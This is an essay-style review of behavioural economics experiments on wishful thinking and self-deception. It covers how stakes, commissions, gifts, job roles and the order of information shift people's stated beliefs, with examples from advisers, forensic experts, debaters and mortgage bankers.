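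Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, points out that the weight can belong either to the prior or to the evidence. The investor would reach 43 per cent if she had started at 60 and read the trial honestly, or if she had started at 50 and treated the likelihood ratio as 3/4. An observer could tell which she had done only by seeing her answers over a long run of evidence. After ten trials as discouraging as the first, an honest reader would put the drug's chances at about 0.1 per cent. An investor who had inflated only her prior would be at 0.15 per cent, and one who had treated every likelihood ratio as 3/4 would still be at 5 per cent.

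### Paying people when something is true

Economists use two separate payments to find out what people believe and not just what they say. They pay participants one if something turns out to be true, regardless of their answer, and the other if their answer is accurate. They also assign the stakes at random, so that participants' existing beliefs don't influence which stakes they get.

Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. Half were "farmers", who earned more if the price ended high, and half were "bakers", who earned more if it ended low. Both also earned a bonus for accurate predictions. Prices could range from £4,000 to £16,000, and the farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers'. The bonus gave cautious farmers a reason to predict lower prices, because it would partly make up for their lower earnings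 if the price fell. The £452 gap excludes 13 students who admitted to slanting their predictions, and including them reduces it to £390.

He also considered whether students had thought the task hopeless and just named the price they wanted. If so, the bias should have been weakest among students who were confident and those who thought markets were predictable, but it was stronger in both groups.

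Other experiments have found less evidence of wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) could not replicate the result and found apparent pessimism instead. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, randomly attached $80 prizes to outcomes including virtual dice rolls, past temperatures and quiz scores. Engelmann and colleagues count wishful thinking in one of the three tasks. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, tested whether people respond more strongly to good financial news than to bad. On average they did not, and they updated close to Bayes' rule. Individuals varied widely, but Barron found no sizeable group that favoured good news.

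Engelmann and colleagues suspected that these experiments had used the wrong kind of stake, since most had promised people gains. In their own first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, whatever the participants answered. They were right 72.3 per cent of the time when the patch tilted in the safe direction and 68.6 per cent when it tilted in the direction linked to shocks. Their confidence ratings, which paid best when honest, showed much the same bias, so they were probably not just pressing the more comforting key.

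The effect also appeared in three online experiments that replaced shocks with losses of money. A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses and gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time. Both groups could earn the same amount. People facing losses were about 14 points worse at recognising the pattern that cost them money. People facing gains showed a reversed bias of about 5 points, as if they were reluctant to believe they had won money.

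Hedging may explain the reversal. Someone who says she did not see the winning pattern still has a chance at the accuracy prize if she turns out to have won nothing. The reversal was small and statistically insignificant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, who have little reason to hedge. If hedging is the explanation, the participants facing gains may not have been pessimistic, and part of the difference between losses and gains lies in what people said rather than what they believed.

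These experiments also tested whether people weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by being wrong. Under Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a fivefold rise in the accuracy bonus should have cut the gap between farmers and bakers to a fifth. Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 and found no reduction. Engelmann and colleagues raised theirs by factors of 20 to 200. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no less wishful overall. The larger bonus helped only some people, in a dot-counting task where they could get better evidence by counting. Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a revised model in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, but not beyond it. This model fits Alston's reader much better than Brunnermeier and Parker's does.

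If people do not calculate the downside, something simpler must produce the bias. Scott Alexander's blog post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* suggests that it comes from how brains learn from reward. If brains learned from reward what to see, they would soon stop seeing lions, because seeing one is unpleasant. But turning one's head to check a yellowish blob is an action, and unpleasant results can discourage actions. In the same way, a man who dreads his tax bill learns not to open the file. Alexander offers this as speculation. It may describe an editor who never gets round to reading a report, but looking away is unlikely to explain the result from Engelmann and colleagues, who flashed the same kind of patch for the same fraction of a second whichever direction was paired with a shock.

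### Two carts and a coloured ball

Qiao tested whether a reward affects which explanation people choose. A computer picked urn X or urn Y, then tossed a coin to choose between two carts, each holding its own version of both urns. The 193 students at Purdue University saw one ball from the chosen urn and stated the probability that it came from an X. They knew what every urn contained but not which cart was in use. In one block of tasks they earned the same whichever urn the computer had picked, and in the other they earned about 13 cents more if it had picked X.

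In one task, a purple ball implied a 74 per cent chance of X if it came from cart A and a 29 per cent chance if it came from cart B. Purple balls were more common in cart B, so B was the better explanation, though not by much. Under Bayes' rule, a person should average the two figures, weighted by how likely the ball is to have come from each cart, which gives 49 per cent. Someone who adopts the best explanation and ignores the other would answer 29 per cent.

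Paying more for an X raised the stated probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. Qiao had sorted the students by the answers they gave when nothing depended on the urn. Among the 33 who adopted one explanation, the stated probability rose by 8.4 points. Among the 132 who averaged, it rose by 0.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The remaining 28 mostly stuck to the starting probabilities. Under looser statistical assumptions, a third of the students counted as adopting one explanation, and their shift was 4.9 points.

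The weight formula shows why a person who commits to one explanation could move so far. With a w of 1.8, the averager in this task would go from 49 to 63 per cent. The same weight would make cart A seem the better explanation to the student who commits to one, because A makes the profitable urn likelier. She would switch to cart A and go from 29 to 83 per cent, and could still tell herself that she had followed the evidence. When neither urn paid more, seven students' answers were close to the single-explanation prediction. When urn X paid more, six of the seven moved much closer to the answers that the more favourable cart implied.

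But the same weight for everybody cannot produce Qiao's averages. A half-point shift near 50 per cent corresponds to a w of about 1.02, while switching carts required a w above 1.5 in every task where a switch was possible. The students who relied on one explanation must therefore also have been more strongly influenced by the money, or have made some error that the formula leaves out. Qiao did not ask which cart they had in mind. The shift should also have been larger in tasks where a smaller w was enough to make them switch. The results leaned that way, but too weakly to rule out chance.

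Much of the disagreement between the experiments could come from how open their evidence was to interpretation. Barron told participants exactly how their evidence was generated, as did Charness and Dave, who found that people with a stake in the answer updated closer to Bayes' rule. Mayraz's price charts supported many predictions, and the gap between farmers and bakers was wider on the charts that left students less sure. Engelmann and colleagues found a bias of about 8 points for their hardest patches and 2.4 for the easiest. Some of the larger bias under uncertainty is arithmetic, since the same weight shifts an uncertain person's belief further than a confident person's.

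Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because in Engelmann and colleagues' last experiment, the people who hoped for gains faced patterns as unclear as the people who feared losses. Fear of loss cannot be the whole explanation either, since Mayraz's farmers and Qiao's students could only gain. The kind of reasoner matters too, but an experiment may be unable to detect its effect. Even if Barron's participants included people who seize on one explanation, the money could not have made them switch, because they had only one to choose from. Comparing responses to good and bad news would also have missed a weight that affects only the prior, because such a weight changes a person's starting belief and not how she responds to news.

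## What do bribes, gifts and commissions do to judgement?

Mayraz paid his "farmers" more if the price of wheat ended high, whatever they had predicted. A bribe or commission instead pays people for what they decide or recommend, regardless of the truth, so they can collect it without changing their beliefs.

Suppose a hospital's buyer must choose between two suppliers of beds. One supplier might offer him €5,000 if he picks its beds, which is a bribe. It might send him a case of wine and ask for nothing in return, which is a gift. Or he might be an outside adviser who tells the hospital that the supplier will pay him 3 per cent of the sale, which is a disclosed commission.

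The effect of each payment depends on the buyer. A purely selfish buyer does whatever pays him most and doesn't mind knowing it. A purely honest one picks the beds he thinks are best. A self-deceiving buyer wants both the money and a good opinion of himself, so he favours the supplier only if he can persuade himself that its beds deserve it.

| | Selfish judge | Honest judge | Self-deceiving judge |
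|---|---|---|---|
| **Bribe tied to the decision** | Sells the decision if the money outweighs the risk of punishment | Refuses | Comes to prefer the briber's beds, if the comparison is close enough |
| **Gift with no condition** | Drinks the wine and forgets the supplier, unless he hopes for more | Chooses as he would have anyway | Gains nothing from either choice, so has no reason to deceive himself |
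| **Disclosed commission** | Recommends the beds that pay, if the hospital will still listen | Recommends the best beds | Comes to prefer the beds that pay, and feels candid about it |

When a bribe or commission is on offer, the selfish judge and the self-deceiving judge usually make the same recommendation, though only the self-deceiving judge changes his mind. An observer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which kind of judge made it.

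### Learning of the commission too late

*Bribing the Self* (Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it matters when advisers learn about a commission. Advisers recommended one of two lotteries to a client, and earned $1 if they recommended a particular one. Some learned which lottery carried the commission before they evaluated the two, and others learned it afterwards, but all of them knew before they gave their advice.

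Whether an adviser learns about the dollar before or after comparing the lotteries should make no difference if she is selfish or honest. A selfish adviser recommends whichever lottery pays her, and an honest one ignores the dollar. But a self-deceiving adviser needs to know about the dollar while she is still comparing the lotteries, so that she can dwell on the paid one's advantages. If she has already decided that the other lottery is better, she has to change her mind for a dollar, and she will probably notice herself doing it.

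The order mattered. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) cites the experiment as evidence that advisers who judge the options before they know their own incentive are less tempted to favour themselves afterwards. Greed cannot explain this effect, since advisers were offered the same dollar in both orders.

It is less clear what the self-deceiving advisers deceived themselves about. People can disagree about how much risk a stranger should take when choosing between two lotteries, and an adviser could change their mind about that without getting any facts wrong. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia group the result with others in which people distort their beliefs about what is fair.

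An adviser earns no commission on the beliefs she states or the choices she makes for herself, so these help show whether she believes her own advice. If she steers a client to the lottery that pays her a commission but would take the other one herself, she knows her advice is biased. If she would take the same lottery herself, she has probably convinced herself that it is better. Researchers have used the same reasoning to study financial advisers' own portfolios.

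### The motorcyclist and the driver

The idea of varying the order goes back to an experiment on lawsuits. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. If they couldn't agree on a settlement within half an hour, they had to accept the award of a judge who had read the same pages. The economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure in detail.

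Before negotiating, each person guessed the judge's award and said what settlement a neutral party would think fair. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus, which gave both sides a reason to be accurate. Some people learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. Others learned it after reading the testimony and making both judgements, just before the negotiation began.

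Players lost money by failing to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them, and the driver started with $10. If a pair never settled, the driver paid the motorcyclist the judge's award of $30,560, or $3.06, and each player paid $2.50 in legal fees. That left the motorcyclist with 56 cents and the driver with $4.44, so both would have done better with any immediate settlement between 56 cents and $5.56.

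Many pairs still failed to settle. In this series of experiments, the motorcyclists' guesses at the award were on average almost twice as high as the drivers', although both had read the same pages. Earlier experiments had shown that pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle, but stubbornness could have caused both the extreme guesses and the refusal to compromise. Assigning the order at random ruled out that explanation. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that the 1995 experiment showed the bias to be a cause of deadlock. Autor notes that once the researchers allowed for the gap between the two sides' guesses, the order seemed to make no further difference.

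This is stronger evidence of changed belief than the advisers' recommendations, because nobody paid the motorcyclists to guess high. They lost the bonus if they guessed wrong, and lost more in legal fees if they acted on a wrong guess. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to people evaluating information selectively. According to Autor's notes, the researchers expected it to matter when people learned their side, because people can more easily read evidence in a biased way than change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If so, the people who learned their side late were protected by attachment to their first opinion, which in other settings would count as confirmation bias.

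The 1997 experiment used the same case with 98 business students, whose grades in a negotiation class depended on how well they did. Half of them had to list the weaknesses in their own case after reading it. In the other half, 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle, and the motorcyclists' guesses exceeded the drivers' by about $22,000 on average. Among those who listed weaknesses, one pair out of 23 (4 per cent) failed to settle, and the gap was under $5,000. The exact rate means little with so few pairs, but the difference is large. In earlier work, simply warning people about the bias had achieved nothing. Those who were warned expected their opponent to be biased and thought themselves immune.

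### Choosing what to see first

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested whether advisers would protect themselves from a commission's influence if they could. Their experiments involved 9,323 advisers and used a product of uncertain quality, so advisers could be wrong about it. Product A was an urn with five balls, three worth $2 each to the client and two worth nothing. A coin toss decided whether product B was good, with four $2 balls, or bad, with two. The adviser did not see the toss, but saw one ball drawn from B. She also learned which product would earn her a 15-cent commission.

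By Bayes' rule, a $2 ball raises the chance that B is good from 50 to 67 per cent, which makes B worth $1.33 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A. A worthless ball lowers the chance to 25 per cent and makes B worth $1.00. An adviser who ignored the ball to get her 15-cent commission therefore cost her client an average of 13 cents if she recommended A after a $2 ball, or 20 cents if she recommended B after a worthless one.

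In a preliminary experiment, 299 advisers could not choose whether to see the ball or the commission first. When the two pointed to different products, 79 per cent of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, against 62 per cent of those who saw the ball first. When the two agreed, the figures were 89 and 86 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. So the order mattered only when advisers had a conflict to rationalise. But 62 per cent is a high rate for people who had judged the products before they knew which one would pay them, so plain greed was probably common too.

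To explain the effect of order, the researchers adapted a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which a person's earlier self controls what her later self remembers. The earlier self can bury an unwelcome signal, but the later self knows that she does this, so a blank memory makes her suspicious. Let φ be the chance that the signal conflicts with the commission, λ the chance that she takes the signal in at all, and p the share of unwelcome signals that she buries. If she remembers nothing, the chance that the signal was unwelcome is

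φ(1 − λ + λp) / (1 − λ + λpφ)

Suppose half of all signals are bad news and an adviser suppresses her memory of every bad one she notices. If she notices only half of the signals she sees, then when she remembers nothing, there is a 67 per cent chance that the signal was bad, and she may still feel able to take the commission. If she notices nine in ten, the chance is 91 per cent, and forgetting gives her little excuse. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia assume that people pay more attention to what they see first, so an adviser who sees the signal before learning about her commission has less room to deceive herself.

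In the main experiment, advisers chose whether to see the ball or the commission first. When the choice was free, 45 per cent of a general online sample and 55 per cent of 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law chose the ball. In another group, 30 per cent gave up 5 cents, a third of the commission, to see the ball first. In a further group, 41 per cent gave up the same amount to see the commission first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia conclude that 30 per cent of people want to limit their ability to distort their own beliefs, and that over 40 per cent want to enable such distortion.

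The 30 per cent figure is easier to accept. Among people who chose freely to see the ball first, 41 per cent of the general sample and 53 per cent of the professionals said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 5 and 7 per cent of those who chose the other order. In a later task, advisers could put off learning their commission until they had given their advice. About 55 per cent of those who had wanted to see the ball first put it off, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

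People might want to see the commission first for innocent reasons, such as curiosity about what they will earn. When the researchers cut the commission to 1 cent, 13 per cent of people still gave up 5 cents to see it first, and they cannot have done so for profit. The share rose to 41 per cent with a 15-cent commission and 44 per cent with a 30-cent one. Most of the demand therefore depended on the commission being worth gaining, though people may also be more curious about 15 cents than about 1 cent.

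Each adviser had a three-in-four chance of seeing the commission and the ball in the order she wanted. This random assignment let the researchers check whether selfish people had simply chosen one order and scrupulous people the other. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who chose to see the commission first were 19.5 percentage points more likely to recommend the paid product when it was the worse one. Among advisers who didn't, the two groups behaved alike. Those who wanted to see the commission first recommended the paid product about 10 percentage points less often if they had to see the ball first.

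The advisers who asked to see their commission first created the conditions for their own bias and benefited from it, even though philosophers such as Alfred Mele have argued that a person who sets out to deceive herself will see through the attempt. The advisers may not have thought of it as self-deception, because asking to see the commission first feels like a much smaller step than deciding to believe a falsehood.

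### What the advisers believed

After giving their advice, the advisers stated how likely it was that B was the bad version, and earned a further 15 cents for an answer in the right range. On average, they reacted too little to the ball. On a scale where 1 is the response that Bayes' rule requires, they scored 0.38 when the ball favoured their commission and 0.31 when it went against it. After a worthless ball, Bayes' rule gives a 75 per cent chance that B is bad. An adviser who responded at these average rates would say 60 per cent if the ball favoured their commission and 58 per cent if it went against it.

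A two-point difference in belief is tiny compared with the differences in what the advisers recommended. In the weight formula, it corresponds to a w of about 1.04. It was also too small to make the worse product look better. The two products are equally good for the client when the chance that B is bad is 50 per cent, so an adviser who puts it at 58 per cent still thinks A is better for the client. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, only about one in six moved their beliefs in the wrong direction. Most of those who recommended the worse product had probably not convinced themselves that it was better.

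The advisers may have told themselves that the difference was too small to matter, or that a little salesmanship was fair, but the experiment did not measure such beliefs. Advisers who saw the commission first also reacted less to the ball when it supported their commission, which looks more like inattention than bias in their own favour. Advisers stated their beliefs after recommending a product, so some may have adjusted those beliefs to suit the advice. The effect of order is good evidence that advisers are not simply greedy, but it doesn't show that they come to believe what they tell the client.

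One feature of the design could have affected all these results. To produce as many conflicts as possible, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia always attached the commission to B when B was bad and to A when B was good. They did not tell the advisers this, but a suspicious adviser might have guessed that the product with the commission was the worse buy. In April, Lai, Wang and Yang (2026), of National Taiwan University, registered a laboratory replication under the same title in which the commission does not depend on quality. Clients will also know how the advice comes about, and everyone will play many rounds and see the outcomes. The registration gives no results, and the study is due to run until February 2027. With about 300 people, it should be large enough to test the effect of order, but Lai and colleagues do not expect it to be large enough to replicate the findings on who prefers which order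 and what happens when they get it.

### A gift that asks for nothing

Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, found that people repay a stranger's gift at somebody else's expense, even when they will never meet the stranger again and have no reason to do so.

In one experiment, a buyer earned a fixed wage for choosing between two products on behalf of a client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs. Before anyone knew what the products were worth, one of the two producers could give up a token, and the buyer would receive two. The buyer could not refuse the gift and owed nothing in return. Everyone was anonymous and played with new partners in each round, and neither the producers nor the client learned which product she had chosen. The gift therefore gave her no information about the product, and she could not get another gift by favouring the giver.

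Buyers chose the giver's product twice as often as they did when gifts were impossible. Some products were plainly inferior, in that the rival product offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. Fewer than 10 per cent of buyers chose such a product when gifts were impossible, but nearly half chose it when its producer had sent a gift. Buyers chose the better product more than 90 per cent of the time when gifts were impossible, but less than 60 per cent of the time when its producer could have sent a gift and didn't.

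The buyers' beliefs seem to have stayed accurate. Without gifts, their choices matched what clients themselves preferred in 92 per cent of cases, so they could tell which product was better. At the end they estimated how often they had chosen what the client would have wanted. They were paid for accuracy, and on average they were about right. In another version, buyers kept the product themselves. The gift then had a much smaller effect, and none when the giver's product was much worse than its rival. If the gift had improved their opinion of the product, they should have wanted it for themselves as well.

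The gift therefore changed what buyers did, with little sign that it changed what they believed. Questionnaires suggested that they understood the giver's intentions perfectly well but felt obliged to repay the gift regardless. Malmendier and Schmidt propose that a gift creates a bond, which makes the recipient care more about the giver's welfare relative to the client's, and that the bond is stronger when the gift is a surprise. In their experiment, buyers favoured the giver in 68 per cent of cases, but in only 50 per cent when the gift was three times as large, apparently because they had come to expect it.

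The usual remedies did badly in this experiment. Limiting the size of gifts would not have helped if small ones worked better. Disclosure did not help either, since buyers behaved much the same when the client could see the gift and the purchase. Letting the client offer the buyer a share of the profits reduced the gift's effect, but clients offered a share in only 30 per cent of cases, and buyers who had hoped for one and got none favoured the gift-giver even more.

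### Drug companies and doctors

Outside the laboratory, the best-studied gifts are those that drug companies give to doctors. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a 2004 estimate that the industry spent $8,000 to $15,000 a year on marketing to each physician in the United States, including dinners, conferences in attractive places and speaking fees. They also report that Wazana (2000) reviewed 29 studies and concluded that gifts were associated with higher prescribing of the sponsor's drugs.

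Such a link could arise in several ways. A doctor who attends a sponsored conference may learn something true about the drug, in which case she should change her mind. She may prescribe it because she wants an invitation to the next conference or feels that she owes the company something, without thinking any better of the drug. Or the company may have invited her because she already prescribed it, as the makers of heart drugs funded Joel Morganroth because of methods he already used. Malmendier and Schmidt cite Dana and Loewenstein (2003) as concluding that the field studies cannot separate these causes. Malmendier and Schmidt's own experiment shows that obligation alone can be enough to produce such a link, but not how much of the prescribing it explains.

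Asking doctors why they prescribe a sponsor's drug doesn't help much. In a survey by Steinman and colleagues (2001), 39 per cent of medical residents thought that companies' gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84 per cent thought that gifts affected other doctors' prescribing. The buyers in *You Owe Me* also thought that other people were more easily swayed than themselves, although they judged their own behaviour accurately. The residents may have been less sure than the buyers how gifts affected them, because it is much harder to tell which of two drugs suits a patient than which of two simple lotteries pays more.

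### Keeping the incentive out of sight

The experiments on timing suggest a simple remedy, which is to let people judge a case before they learn what they stand to gain. A firm could have its advisers assess a new fund before it announces the commission, and a court could have an expert write a report before learning which side is paying.

The delay only works if advisers see the evidence before they learn about the commission. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia showed the ball and the commission on the same screen, advisers behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. The delay also has to come early in the relationship, since an adviser who has sold the same fund for years already knows what it pays. Chen and Gesche (2017), whom Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cite, suggest that first impressions can influence experts for a long time, which would help if the first impression is honest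 and hurt otherwise.

This remedy does not stop a selfish adviser, who can still change her recommendation once she hears about the money. To stop her, the firm would have to hide the commission until she had given her advice, or stop paying it. Attorneys and others whose role reveals their side from the start cannot use the remedy, but they can list the weaknesses of their own case, as the business students did.

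If advisers choose when to see their commission, many of those who need to see it later won't, because the more selfish ones were more likely to want it first. Somebody else could choose for them, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested this by letting outsiders set the order in which an adviser saw the information. Of the outsiders who earned money if the adviser sold the product that paid her a commission, 58 per cent showed her the commission first, compared with 44 per cent of those who earned money if she gave the client the better advice. Some of them evidently understood how the order would affect her advice, so a manager whose own bonus depends on sales may not be the right person to decide it.

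## Do people come to believe what their jobs require?

The advisers in the commission experiments had a few cents at stake for a few minutes. A job provides a living for years, so if a stake can change what people believe, a job should. But a link between a job and a belief is hard to interpret. *Police Work and Political Identity* (Goncalves and Tuttle, 2024) reports that police officers in Florida are 13.7 percentage points more likely to be registered Republicans than registered voters in general.

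If police officers are more likely than other voters to be Republicans, a simple comparison of the two groups can't show why. Republicans may be keener to join the police, which would be selection. Officers may register as Republicans to get on with their sergeant, without changing their private views. Or police work may change their politics. Only in the last case do people come to believe something because of their job.

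As in the experiments on wishful thinking, researchers can rule out selection by assigning people at random, and they can discourage insincerity by paying for accurate answers. They can also look at what people do with their own money. But real careers aren't assigned at random, so it is difficult to rule out both selection and insincerity for a real job.

### Experts who thought they had been hired

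In American courts, each side can hire its own psychologist to judge how dangerous an offender is. Field studies suggested that opposing experts tended to score the same sexual offenders on the same tests in ways that helped their own side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that this could happen without any expert changing her mind, because attorneys may choose experts whose attitudes suit them.

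In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) therefore staged a fake legal case in which they, rather than attorneys, assigned experts to each side. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk tests in return for coming back three weeks later to score case files at $100 each. The 108 who came back met a retired lawyer, who talked to them for 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same three offenders from real case files. Only four people guessed that the consultation was fake.

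On one of the tests, a psychopathy checklist scored from 0 to 40, the prosecution's experts rated all three offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. In research settings, two people's scores for the same offender fall within two points of each other 92 per cent of the time. Murrie's team compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if each pair had met in court. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary error should have produced a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs.

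The largest difference between the groups had a d of 0.85, meaning that their average scores were 0.85 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals' scores spread within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a prosecution expert picked at random would score an offender higher than a random defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

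Selection cannot explain this, and pay does not easily explain it either. Both groups earned $100 a file whatever they wrote, so they had no financial reason to move in opposite directions unless they hoped a pleased client would hire them again. Fifteen minutes with a lawyer who treated them as members of his team was apparently enough to move them.

It is less clear that the experts believed their scores. Nobody paid them for accuracy, and an expert who wanted more work could have added a few points on purpose. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie says that most expert witnesses think they do their job objectively. When the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, participants typically named people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners,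 older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts. Murrie and Boccaccini call this a "blind spot". People who had deceived themselves would be likely to answer this way, but so, presumably, would experts who had skewed their scores on purpose.

### Fifteen minutes to prepare

Debating competitions come closer to ruling out both selection and insincerity. The organisers announce a motion, assign each team at random to propose or oppose it, and give everyone 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters then argue for an hour in front of adjudicators, and a good performance earns them standing among other debaters. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, just before the first speech and again after the last.

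For example, one motion regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters had to state the probability that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The proposers would have liked this to be true. If a debater stated the probability r, her chance of winning a cash prize was

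1 − (R − r)²

where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. This rule rewards honesty. Someone who really thinks a statement is 70 per cent likely has a 79 per cent chance of the prize if she says so, and only a 75 per cent chance if she exaggerates and says 90.

At the start of the tournaments, before the debaters knew the motions, the two sides gave the same answers to factual questions like this one. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers were 7 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that would help it. The debaters also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. The two sides' estimates differed by 6 points. Confidence in their own speaking cannot explain this gap, because the estimates excluded their own debate.

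A 7-point gap is modest, equivalent to a w of about 1.15 in the weight formula if the two sides moved equally far from 50 per cent. But that w is much larger than the 1.04 for the beliefs of advisers on commission, and the debaters gained nothing directly by believing their own case.

Hearing the other side for an hour did little to close the gap. Afterwards, debaters could think of more arguments for their opponents' position (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), so they had been listening. Yet the gap was still 5 points on factual questions and had grown to 8 on the question about other rooms, though either change could be due to chance. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked factual questions again on the second day of the online tournaments, about 80 per cent of the post-debate gap remained, although the debaters had argued about something else in the meantime.

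By contrast, disagreement between left-wing and right-wing debaters on the factual questions shrank from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debates gave them no further reason to defend it. Schwardmann and colleagues think belief in the assigned positions lasted because debaters had to keep defending them.

The prize at the online tournaments was either €5 or €50. The larger prize did not reduce the gap on factual questions. It may have reduced the gap on the question about other rooms from 9 points to 5, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend, had a 69 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65 per cent for the debaters. At €50, persuading themselves therefore cost the debaters about €2 per question on average, which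 is good evidence that most of them believed the answers they gave.

The debaters may not have wanted their side's facts to be true, at least not at first. They had spent their preparation time collecting arguments for one side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this explained part of the effect. A debater who has thought of four reasons for a motion and two against it should allow for the fact that she was looking for reasons in favour. If she doesn't, her belief will shift towards the motion even if she has no wish to believe it. The same could happen to a press officer who spends his working days looking for good news about his company.

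Experience helped a little. The gap on factual questions was 10 points among debaters with less than the typical number of years' experience and 4 points among the more experienced. On the question about other rooms, experience made no difference. Debaters showed the bias even though their community knows about it. Adjudicators, who are usually experienced debaters themselves, predicted it and even overestimated it on the factual questions.

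Debaters whose opinions matched the side they drew also got higher marks from the adjudicators. If sincerity makes people more persuasive, someone who earns a living by persuading would benefit from believing the case they argue.

Schwardmann and colleagues found a much smaller effect among debaters than laboratory studies had found. In the seven comparable laboratory studies they collected, people's judgements differed by 0.87 standard deviations on average. Among the debaters, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations for factual beliefs and 0.18 averaged over all three measures. One of those measures was a choice between charities, and the two sides' choices hardly differed before the debate. The forensic experts' largest effect was as big as the laboratory average, but they were making a different kind of judgement. They also had no prize for accuracy, so some of the difference between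 the sides' experts may have reflected loyalty to the client rather than belief.

### Their own houses and their own savings

After the financial crisis of 2008, many people suspected that the bankers who had turned home loans into securities knew a crash was coming and kept quiet because their pay depended on sales. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this with public records of the bankers' own property deals. Bankers are not assigned to mortgage work at random, but their property deals give evidence of what they believed, because a banker who foresaw the crash could sell his own house even while lying to his clients.

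They traced 400 mid-level managers in the business, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, picked from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. The first comparison group was stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and probably also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. The second was lawyers who did not specialise in property.

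House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30 per cent. The managers did not sell in time, and between 2004 and 2006 they were more likely than the comparison groups to buy a second home or trade up to a more expensive one. Their property investments also did significantly worse. The managers who did particularly badly worked on the selling side of the business or for firms whose share prices fell most in the crisis.

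The managers seem to have been too optimistic about their own careers as well as about house prices. A manager with a large bonus might have bought a house to live in despite expecting its price to fall. But if he knew that a crash was coming, he should also have expected the bonuses to stop, and spent less on a house relative to his income than before. The managers spent slightly more. When the bust came, they sold their recent purchases more often than the analysts did, especially if they had lost their jobs.

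This is strong evidence against a general conspiracy of silence, but it does not rule out all dishonesty by the managers. Cheng and colleagues mention emails, disclosed in lawsuits, in which people who worked on mortgage securities called them garbage. A banker could sell a bond despite thinking its loans were terrible, and still expect house prices across the country to hold up. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought about subprime loans. Some may also have protected themselves by betting against housing shares, which property records would not show.

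The purchases also don't show where the optimism came from. Working among other optimists who depended on the same boom could have produced it. But Cheng and colleagues also suggest that firms exposed to the mortgage market may prefer to hire over-optimistic people, who need less money to motivate them. In that case, the employees would already have been optimistic when they were hired.

Financial advisers often live on commissions from the funds they sell, and many recommend expensive funds whose managers try to beat the market. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, obtained the records of Canadian advisers and their clients, including the advisers' personal investment accounts. Clients could not see these accounts unless an adviser chose to show them.

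Financial advisers typically invested their own money the way they told their clients to. In a 2016 draft of the paper by Linnainmaa and colleagues, 4,733 advisers held only 1.1 per cent of their own investments in cheap index funds, compared with 1.4 per cent for their clients. Both groups bought funds that had recently done well. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 39 per cent chance that one of his clients bought it in the same month. For the clients of a randomly chosen adviser, the chance was 2 to 4 per cent. After fees and an adjustment for risk, advisers' portfolios lost about 3 per cent a year, much as their clients' did.

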